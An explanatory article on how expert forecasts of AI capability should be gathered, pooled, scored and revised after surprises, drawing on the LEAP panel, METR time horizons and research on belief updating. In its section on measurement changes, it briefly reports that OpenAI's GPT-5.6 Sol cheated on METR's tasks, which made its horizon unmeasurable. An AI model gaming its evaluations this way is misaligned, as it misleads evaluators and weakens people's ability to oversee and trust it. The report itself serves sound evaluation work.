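# Eliciting expert judgment about AI when capabilities jump

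## What expert elicitation is and what a capability jump does to it

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as numbers, usually probabilities or ranges, so that others can combine the answers and later check them. Engineers have used it to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and volcanologists to estimate the odds of an eruption, because both fields have to make decisions before the data are available. In artificial intelligence, the usual question is how capable systems will be by a given date. The answers can be out of date before anyone publishes them if there is a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than most forecasters expected.

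In the spring of 2026, an AI result nearly overtook experts' year-end forecast while they were still being surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May. Participants forecast the longest "80% time horizon" that AI would reach by the end of 2026. This is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for proven forecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.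 That passed the public's median and fell 18 minutes short of the experts'. The median expert had expected 1.9 hours of growth by the end of December, and 1.6 hours of it had already occurred with more than seven months left.

The model came early, but the forecasts were also low. In January 2026 METR (2026) had put the doubling time of horizons since 2023 at 131 days. At that pace 1.5 hours on 20 April becomes 3.1 hours in early September and about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling every 216 days or so, close to the seven months that METR had first reported in March 2025 for the whole record since 2019. (These doubling times describe the 50% horizon, though METR finds the 80% trend very similar.)

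### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of LEAP, which began in June 2025. Over the first three waves, 339 experts took part: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. A domain expert is someone who works in or researches the field, whatever their forecasting record, and LEAP finds such people through citations, conference papers and employers. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

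Each survey has five or six questions. The surveys are meant to run about once a month, but the eighth opened about ten months after the first. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public receive $8 per survey. There are also prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Most earlier surveys of AI researchers collected forecasts once and never updated them. LEAP is a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people replied. For instance, the eighth wave repeated a question from the first and found somewhat higher expectations of AI's impact. But a panel can't show how a capability jump between waves changes forecasts until the next wave, and it does little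 to account for a jump during a wave. Someone who answered on 21 April had different evidence from someone who answered on 10 May, and a single median combines their forecasts.

Employees of the leading AI labs are underrepresented among the members, which matters when capabilities jump. They made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, and the headline results barely change. The results still lack what the lab employees who didn't respond knew, because weighting can only give more influence to those who did.

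### What a time horizon measures

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) set out in a March post on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task of length t is

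1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve: h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is always the shorter of the two. For the early Mythos Preview the values were about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do whatever a professional does in three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people whose times set the horizon to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a program can check, while most jobs are messier.

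There is dispute over how much messier real work is than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with company data on real internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam got the METR-scale numbers by converting other benchmark scores, so some of that gap may come from the conversion. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a policymaker, because a panel could forecast METR's number perfectly without establishing what AI can do in an office.

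### Pooling and scoring the answers

The simplest way to combine many forecasts into one is a linear pool, which averages the members' probability distributions. When LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the median answer was 18%. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' distributions, and the middle half of the result ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. About 53% of the variance came from each person's own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between people. A median reported alone, such as "3.4 hours", shows neither. A known defect of linear pools is that the average of individually well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated.

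A forecaster is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so one surprise cannot show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated.

Resolving a question means settling it by a rule stated in advance, once the outcome is known. LEAP's panelists see the rule when they answer. After a question resolves, the organisers can score the forecasts. The standard formula for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better.

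If a forecaster gives 80% to "some model passes three hours by December", the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one does and 0.64 if none does. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.20, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. This is a proper scoring rule because honest reporting gives the best expected score. LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to rules of this kind. For quantities such as hours, it typically asks for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and proper rules exist for those too.

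### Three events that pass for a jump

A jump in a measurement like METR's may come from a real rise in ability, the discovery of an ability that already existed, or a change in the test, and all three occurred in the spring of 2026.

The evidence for a real rise is good, but the size of the rise is uncertain. At 80% success, the early Mythos Preview's time horizon was double the best earlier public result, about 90 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The intervals around the two figures overlap (1.6 to 6.7 hours against 52 to 159 minutes), but both models faced the same tasks, so the comparison is firmer than the overlap suggests. At 50% success the gain was smaller, from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 17.4 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos release, converts a composite benchmark score into time horizons and estimates a far larger gain of 2.86 doublings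 in two months, which would put the 50% horizon at 87 hours. METR's test could hardly have confirmed that, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not measure reliably above that length.

Late discovery is harder to see from outside. On 19 May, eight days after the LEAP survey closed, METR published a risk report covering 16 February to 16 March. By Metavert's account, METR judged that the companies' internal models likely already had time horizons of 3 to 4 hours at 80% success. If so, AI companies had in March roughly what the median expert was about to forecast for December. Most of the panel had no way of knowing this. Such lags have continued. METR (2026) recorded observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they came out 47 days later, on 9 November.

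An ability can also go unnoticed because the tester's tools don't bring it out. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks with two sets of testing software and got time horizons of 94 minutes with the older set and 78 with the newer one. The intervals are wide, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 did better with the older software.

Measured horizons also depend on the test. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured some old models again. The 50% horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though neither model had changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster mostly because the tasks were different. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the same post, it showed that fitting other reasonable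 curves would raise some 80% horizons by as much as 100%, about the size of the step from Gemini to Mythos.

In June, METR could not reliably measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR did not endorse any of these figures.

Even on a stable test, gains that look equal can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extends a straight line through doublings of the time horizon assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

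METR changed the test again on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons implies an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. That exceeds every median from the spring, but the panelists had a different set of tasks in mind.

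These causes call for different corrections. After a real rise, a forecaster should raise the estimate of what AI can do and perhaps of how fast it is improving. A forecaster who learns late about an existing ability should mainly revise the starting point and allow for a longer delay between a company developing an ability and the public seeing it. If the test has changed, someone has to convert the old forecast to the new scale before anyone can tell whether it was wrong.

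### What COVID-19 can add

Anyone who relies on expert forecasts through such changes has to decide whom to ask. Experts and superforecasters differed by only six minutes on the time-horizon question, so choosing between them hardly mattered, but an employee who had used an unreleased model might have given a very different number. Forecast users also have to decide how often to ask again and how much to revise an answer after a day like 8 May. Finally, they have to decide what to do about policies based on the old answers, since a rule written when the horizon was 1.5 hours stays in force when the horizon doubles.

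AI has a short record of resolved forecasts, and many of the important ones look decades ahead. COVID-19 offers a second body of evidence, because researchers questioned experts, skilled forecasters and the public during the first year of the pandemic, and the outcome is now known. Answers became outdated quickly then too, and one German survey was out of date within 16 days.

The comparison with epidemics is limited because AI researchers have no shared model of how capabilities grow. Epidemiologists understood long before 2020 that each infected person infects some number of others, and that growth slows as immunity spreads or people reduce their contacts. Experts could be badly wrong about the numbers and still agree on that model. METR's exponential is a line through past results, and it doesn't explain when growth should slow down or speed up.

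The other difference is how long forecasters wait to learn how wrong they were. COVID-19 forecasters often found out within weeks or months and could adjust. In the same LEAP wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the middle estimate of the date if they do. Few people will get useful feedback on that forecast. The pandemic record is a better guide to questions like the one about time horizons, where the first serious test of the forecasts came before the survey closed.

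## How far a forecast should move after a surprise

Someone who expected 1.9 hours of growth by the end of December, and saw 1.6 hours by 8 May, should raise the forecast. How far to raise it depends on what they thought possible beforehand and on how noisy the measurement is. Bayes' rule combines these factors by multiplying the earlier odds between two explanations by how many times more likely the evidence was under one than under the other.

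In an invented example, the time horizon of the best AI model has been doubling every 7 months. A forecaster gives an 80% probability that this trend will continue and a 20% probability that the horizon will now double every 4 months. Six months later, the measured horizon has gone from 1 hour to 4 hours, or two doublings. Under the old trend, it would have doubled 0.86 times (6/7), and under the new trend 1.5 times (6/4). The actual increase was larger than either, but it was much further from the old trend.

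Suppose readings scatter around the true trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The reading is 2.29 standard deviations above the old trend's prediction and 1 above the new trend's. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), which gives 0.073 for the old trend and 0.607 for the new. The reading is therefore 8.3 times as likely under the new trend. The odds on the new trend were 20:80, or 0.25, and rise to 0.25 × 8.3 = 2.07, which is a probability of 2.07/3.07, or about 67%.

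If the standard deviation is 1 doubling instead, the same reading is much weaker evidence. It is 1.14 standard deviations from the old trend and 0.5 from the new, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7 and the probability of the new trend rises only from 20% to about 30%.

Both noise levels are realistic. If METR's range of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for the early Mythos Preview is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling, and the choice of curve alone can shift some 80% horizons by a whole doubling. The starting probability matters as much as the noise. Someone who had given the new trend a 5% chance would reach only 30% with the smaller noise, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still reach very different probabilities.

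### A one-off rise

The example so far leaves out an explanation that would occur to most people who follow AI. Perhaps the horizon rose once, because of a better training method or the late discovery of an existing ability, and will now go back to doubling every 7 months. Say the forecaster takes 10 points from the old trend and gives them to a one-off rise of one doubling. That explanation predicted 1.86 doublings by month 6, closer to the reading than either of the others. With noise of 0.5 doublings, the results are:

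| Explanation | Before | After | Horizon at month 12 | Horizon at month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no jump | 70% | 19% | 3.3 hours | 20 hours |
| One-off rise, then old trend | 10% | 36% | 6.6 hours | 39 hours |
| New trend | 20% | 45% | 8 hours | 181 hours |

Whether the rise was a one-off or the start of a new trend hardly affects the forecast for the next six months, but it makes a large difference to the long-range forecast. Adding the third explanation, which started with a probability of only 10%, lowers the probability of a new trend from 67% to 45% and the median forecast for month 30 from 181 hours to 39 hours. These medians leave out noise in the later reading. Including it would narrow the gap between them but not close it.

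A single further reading couldn't reliably distinguish the new trend from the one-off rise for some time. They predict the same level a little after month 9, and their predictions don't differ by one doubling, which is twice the noise, until about month 19, more than a year after the surprise. The old trend is easier to check, because if it still holds, the 4-hour reading was a fluke and the next one should probably be lower.

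So a forecaster can consistently make a large revision to this year's forecast and a much smaller one to the forecast for 2030, and asking panel members only about the next December won't reveal which explanation they hold. Bayes' rule also doesn't supply explanations that nobody has listed. When a result exceeds every prediction on the list, as this one did, the list itself may need revising.

### Why revisions should average out

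The forecaster can also work out in advance how the forecast is likely to change. In the earlier example, the odds on the two trends are 80:20 and the noise is 0.5 doublings. Suppose the forecaster will learn only whether the reading is above or below 1.18 doublings, halfway between the two predictions. A high reading has a 36% chance and would raise the probability of the new trend from 20% to 42%. A low reading has a 64% chance and would cut it to 8%. The expected probability after the reading is 0.36 × 0.42 + 0.64 × 0.08, or about 20%, the same as before it.

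Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, states the general theorem that the probabilities of an event always form a martingale as information comes in, whatever the event and whatever the news. A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The theorem holds because someone who expects, averaging over everything that might happen, to put the probability at 30% next month already has grounds for putting it at 30% today.

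Predictable revisions are a sign of error. If forecasters use all the information they have, their revisions should be uncorrelated with their earlier ones, because otherwise they could have used the last change to anticipate the next. Nordhaus (1987) tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency* on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, and downward revisions tended to follow downward ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already found a pattern consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes.

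The test needs successive forecasts of the same event, such as those Nordhaus collected. A panel can run it by asking in April and again in August about the horizon at the end of 2026, but not by asking each time about "a year from now", because the event then changes with every survey.

The martingale property requires a forecaster's average expected revision to be zero, but the forecaster can still know which way they will probably revise. In the example above, the forecaster knows they have a 64% chance of revising downwards. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downriver. There is an 80% chance of finding no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the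 sign, which would lower it to zero, so the average is still 8%.

A long, steady drift in one direction can be rational for the same reason. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who thinks AI will end in catastrophe unless researchers first solve the problem of controlling it. Each month without a solution raises the probability of catastrophe a little, and a solution would lower it sharply. This person shouldn't extrapolate the rise and jump to where it seems to lead. A commenter adds that a drift can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, as when several acquaintances announce a change of mind one after another and all of them have read the same paper. In that case, the forecaster should move part of the way back.

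A more basic problem with treating a run of revisions as evidence of error is that the martingale property averages over all the futures a forecaster thought possible, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, and only one of those futures happens. If the new trend is real, a forecaster who first gave it a 20% probability will mostly revise upwards for a while, even if 20% was a reasonable starting estimate and each revision was sound.

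*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) showed that rational forecasters can make predictable errors for decades while they learn. It simulated forecasters who followed Bayes' rule perfectly but didn't know the model behind interest rates, and gave them US data from 1951 onwards. They began by putting little weight on large, lasting shifts in rates, which was sensible after a long history of gold and silver standards. Their forecasts had the same flaws as those of real professionals between 1981 and 2019, including errors that could be predicted from earlier revisions. In further simulations, where the researchers knew the true model, forecasters who started out believing that rates were less persistent than they really were appeared to underreact, while those who believed rates were more persistent appeared to overreact. Even after 70 years, their beliefs were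 still far from the truth, because quarterly movements carry very little information about the long run.

That weakens the inference from Nordhaus's 50 tests. They show that revisions were predictable with hindsight, which could mean that forecasters were slow to use what they knew, or that they were learning about a world they didn't understand. AI forecasters have no agreed model of how capabilities grow, so they are surely also learning about a world they don't understand. If an observer allows for any mistaken model, hardly anything about how forecasters update can be tested. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Molavi. Roughly, observed beliefs fit Bayes' rule as long as people don't come to believe things they had completely ruled out.

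### How much movement is too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property to check the size of revisions without knowing what the news was or what it should have meant. They reason that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain.

They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For one revision from p to q, a little algebra gives

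(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the news arrives, and p − q averages zero because the expected value of q is p. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, both for a single revision and for any series of them. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

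For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

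Overreaction makes movement too large compared with the reduction in uncertainty, and underreaction makes it too small. Augenblick and Rabin model this by raising the strength of the evidence to a power w, with w = 1 for a correct reasoner. In the trend example, the evidence favoured the new trend by 8.3 to 1. A correct reasoner would move from 20% to 67%, somebody with w = 0.75 would move to 55%, and somebody with w = 1.25 to 78%. In their simulations of people receiving twenty signals, w = 0.75 produced 27% too little movement and w = 1.25 produced 27% too much.

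But one series of forecasts proves little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a voter whose probability of a Republican win goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and 44%. The squares of those three changes add up to a movement of 0.21. If the election came next, the total would be 0.40 after a Republican loss or 0.52 after a win. That is about twice the expected 0.23, and it looks erratic. Yet under their formula, one could reject rational updating at the usual 95% level only if the total exceeded about 2.6.

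Too little movement is even harder to prove than too much. A rational forecaster may go from 50% to 100% in a hundred equal steps, as each day passes without the one thing that could prevent the event. The total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is then only 0.0025. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series of forecasts, however smooth, can establish underreaction. This is a problem for judging AI forecasts, because the usual complaint is that forecasters moved too slowly.

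Augenblick and Rabin's main test averages over many independent series, so more questions help. As a rule of thumb, they want a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 50% should contribute 0.25, so reaching 3 takes about 12 such questions, or about 63 that start at 5%. A survey like LEAP, with five or six questions a wave, would need many waves. Having hundreds of panelists doesn't solve this, because they all see the same news, and one Claude release can move all of their forecasts on several questions at once.

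The test also needs probabilities, but LEAP asked for a number of hours. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of such estimates can swing by any amount without breaking any rule, because whether a swing is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. For these estimates, the movement should match the fall in the forecaster's variance. A panel can estimate that variance at least roughly by collecting a 25th and a 75th percentile along with the median.

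Careless reporting can also look like overreaction. Somebody whose real opinion is a steady 30%, but who writes 25% one month and 35% the next, adds movement without learning anything. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, small errors like this had little effect on the statistic, but larger ones inflated it steeply. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, though, that a person whose opinion really fluctuates that much isn't updating rationally anyway. Another test is whether people's current probabilities predict their next revisions, which *Martingale Score* (2025) checks for language models. Noise distorts this test too, because an answer that is too high by accident tends to be lower the next time.

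### When a 5% forecast reaches 50%

A related bound is more useful for judging forecasts that looked dismissive before a jump. A 5% forecast should reach 50% before the question resolves at most one time in ten. To see why, let r be the chance that it does. Suppose we follow the forecast until it reaches 50% or the question resolves, whichever comes first. Because the forecast is a martingale, its average value at that stopping point must still be 5%. The cases that reached 50% contribute at least 0.5r to that average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. So 0.5r is at most 0.05, and r is at most 0.1.

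By the same argument, the chance that a forecast ever grows x-fold should be at most 1/x, so a forecast should double at most half the time. Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and soon more than doubled it. By this bound, an increase that large had less than an even chance of happening. Carlsmith concluded that the first number was too low, and that nobody should adjust a new estimate to make an old one look better. So the bound is for testing a number before giving it. Someone who says 5%, but would go to 50% after a result they give a one-in-four chance, should already be at 12.5% or more.

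Of the 5% forecasts that reach 50%, half should still turn out to be false alarms. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, derive how often this happens. When a forecast starts at p and moves without jumps, and the event never occurs, the chance that the forecast reached x along the way is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

If a well-calibrated forecast starts at 5% and the event never happens, there is a 5.3% chance that the forecast reached 50% along the way. Sudden jumps can only make that chance smaller. Dramatic false alarms are more common when the contest starts out more even. In a two-team game where neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser should at some point reach a 90% chance of winning in about one game out of nine. Aldous has a version for many candidates, in which the expected number who ever reach 50% is two. If five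 AI companies are racing to be first past some threshold, and none of them starts at 50%, usually at least one will become the favourite and then lose.

Here too, finding a fault takes many cases. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared their formula with ESPN's live win probabilities. They found no clear departure from it over 1,832 American football games. Over 8,261 basketball games, ESPN had given eventual losers very high chances of winning more often than the formula predicts. Even then, they could not tell whether the basketball model was overreacting or ESPN's published numbers had some other defect.

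### Why median dates slip

Many AI forecasts are dates, usually summarized by the median, the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. Medians need not be martingales. Suppose a capability has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years, so at the start of 2026 the median is the middle of 2039. If 2026 passes without arrival, the annual chance is still 5% and the median is still 13.5 years away, which is now the middle of 2040. The median slips by a year for every year without arrival, even though the forecaster has made no error.

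The probabilities behind the median do not drift on average. The chance of arrival between 2026 and 2035 starts at 40%. Over the first year, it has a 95% chance of falling to 37% because there is no arrival and a 5% chance of rising to 100% because there is, so its expected value stays at 40%. The mean date also balances, with a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving 19 years earlier. People who watch only the median see small, regular slips until arrival, the event that offsets them, ends the series.

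How fast the median slips depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability over time. Pruss (2023) discusses Alan Hájek's puzzle about a cable installer who will come between 8 am and 4 pm. If every moment is equally likely, the median is noon. If the installer hasn't come by 10 am, the median is 1 pm, so it has slipped one hour in two hours of waiting. The chance of an afternoon visit has risen from 50% to 67%, but there was a 25% chance that the installer would come before 10 and reduce it to zero. If a forecaster is nearly sure that a capability will arrive in 2040, the median hardly moves until 2040 is close.

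A median arrival date can move later just because time passes without the capability arriving, so later dates are poor evidence that forecasters were overconfident. A date that stays the same may hide a change of mind. Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance and gives a median of 2050 in both 2026 and 2031 has in effect raised that chance from about 2.8% to 3.6%. If the median moves earlier, the forecaster must have learned something or reconsidered, because waiting can't cause that. Asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids the confusion, because those answers should form a martingale, meaning that the forecaster should not expect them to rise or fall on average.

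### Surveys triggered by a surprise

Organisers will naturally want to question the panel again right after a day like 8 May. If the forecasters are rational, this doesn't bias the results, even though the organisers are choosing to ask when opinions are most excited. The reason is the optional stopping theorem, which the one-in-ten bound also relied on. Aldous explains that a player in a fair game can use any rule for when to quit and still have a fair bet, so long as the rule doesn't depend on the future. Likewise, if organisers survey at the first surprise, or at year's end if there is none, rational forecasters' answers will average out to the original forecast.

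Any comparison of forecasts over time has to include the year-end answers. In the earlier example, high readings raised the probability of the new trend from 20% to 42%, and low ones cut it to 8%. A panel that surveyed people only after high readings would get 42% every time. Each of those answers would be correct, because the new trend is true in 42% of such cases. But anyone who compared them with the original 20% would think that forecasts tend to rise, because the survey left out the 64% of cases in which they fell.

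Forecasters who overreact or underreact to evidence give wrong answers, and surveys held only after surprises collect those answers when the error is largest. A forecaster who gives the evidence twice its proper weight (w = 2) moves to 67% after a high reading, which is 25 points too high, and to 3% after a low reading, which is 5 points too low. Averaged over both kinds of reading, the forecast is 26%, only 6 points above the correct 20%. A forecaster with w = 0.5 moves to 30% after a high reading, which is 12 points too low, and averages 19%. Much of the error therefore cancels out in regular surveys, but not in surveys held only after high readings.

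It is uncertain whether experts revise their AI forecasts too much or too little after a surprise. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. As the trend example shows, a headline result can be either kind of signal, depending on how noisy the measurement is. Surveying the panel again a few weeks later, before any other important results come out, would help show which error its members made. If their average forecast falls back with no new evidence, they probably overreacted, and if it keeps rising, they were probably slow to update.

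## How people revise forecasts in experiments and forecasting records

Nobody knows exactly how far a panelist should have revised a forecast on 8 May, so it is hard to say who revised too much. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how reliable the evidence is and can calculate the correct revision. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) used three experiments to study how people tell a real change from a fluke, which is the problem a capability jump poses.

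### Neglecting the system behind the signal

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw red and blue balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. After each ball, the participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the main colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn. Both figures stayed on the screen. Each participant judged 18 sequences of 10 balls and earned more money for more accurate probabilities.

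The participants took far too little account of the figures on the screen. Massey and Wu fitted a modified Bayes' rule to the answers to estimate the figures people were in effect using. A blue ball from the 60% urns favours a switch by 1.5 to 1, but participants treated it as about 2.1 to 1. With the 90% urns the correct ratio is 9 to 1, and they used about 5.6 to 1. They treated a 2% chance of a switch as 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%.

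Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal (here, a blue ball) and too little to the system that produced it, meaning how noisy the signals are and how often change occurs. System neglect should make people underreact where change is common and signals are clear, and overreact where change is rare and signals are noisy.

The prediction is about relative size, and people revised too little after a blue ball in 11 of the 12 conditions. With the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, the median revision was 12 percentage points when it should have been 23. With the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, it was 2 points when it should have been 6. The second shortfall is smaller in points but larger as a share of the correct revision, so these raw figures support system neglect less strongly than the fitted ones do.

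In their second experiment, a cleaner test, Massey and Wu gave 32 students sequences with nearly the same correct answer under very different systems. For instance, the correct probability was 41% both for three reds followed by three blues in a noisy, stable system and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a clear, unstable one. The students tended to give higher probabilities in the noisy, stable systems, and 23 of 27 comparisons between conditions came out in the predicted order.

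In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of giving a probability, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They first bet on blue when the true chance that the urn had changed averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable condition, but waited until it was 90% in the clearest and least stable one.

People mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities and overreacted when they made choices. Massey and Wu suggest that people giving a number start from their last one and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between red and blue leaves no room for small adjustments. If they are right, a panel's forecasts could look more volatile when its members can answer "will the horizon pass 8 hours?" only with yes or no than when they give a probability.

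*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a later experiment with 30 people, also found that the system-neglect model described participants' errors well. But Massey and Wu told participants how noisy the signals were and how often the urn switched. AI forecasters have to estimate both from a record of time horizons that goes back only to 2019.

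### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 participants one card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying how much the decks differed. People inferred too much from cards weaker than about 60:40 and too little from cards stronger than about 67:33. They treated the weakest cards as twice as informative as they were. For decades, earlier experiments of this kind had suggested that people generally infer too little from evidence, but Augenblick and colleagues point out that none of the 21 relevant papers in a 2019 survey by Benjamin tested a single signal weaker than 60:40.

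If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength was about

0.88 × S^0.76

Applying this formula to the trend example gives a rough estimate of the error. The clear reading favoured the new trend by 8.3 to 1, which should have raised a forecaster's probability of that trend from 20% to 67%. The forecaster would instead treat it as 4.7 to 1 and move only to 54%. The noisier reading, at 1.7 to 1, is close to the point where overreaction turns into underreaction, so the forecaster would end up near the correct 30%.

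Overreaction to weak evidence matters more as the evidence accumulates. A forecaster would treat a rumour with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1 as if it were 1.16 to 1, which hardly matters once. After ten independent rumours in the same direction, though, the forecaster would be at 52% instead of 39%. This assumes that they judge each rumour separately. When Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of signals, people gave too little weight to how many there were.

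Augenblick and colleagues explain this by proposing that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they assume it is moderate. When even the direction is unclear, the researchers expect people to underreact and stay near their old belief. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were unclear in this way because the lowest was below the early Mythos Preview's horizon and the others were far above it.

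The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on, and compared the answers with a statistical estimate. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices from about 260,000 sporting events and 20 years of stock-index options moved too much when the outcome was far off. Nearer the end, sports prices moved too little, while option prices moved too little or sometimes about the right amount. The market evidence is less direct, because the researchers had to use time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

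Surveys of economic forecasters show a similar split, with more underreaction at short horizons and more overreaction at long ones (Bastianello and Imas, 2025, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*). One Claude release is strong evidence about AI in December but weak evidence about AI in 2050, so a panel forecasting AI might move its December forecast too little and its 2050 forecast too much.

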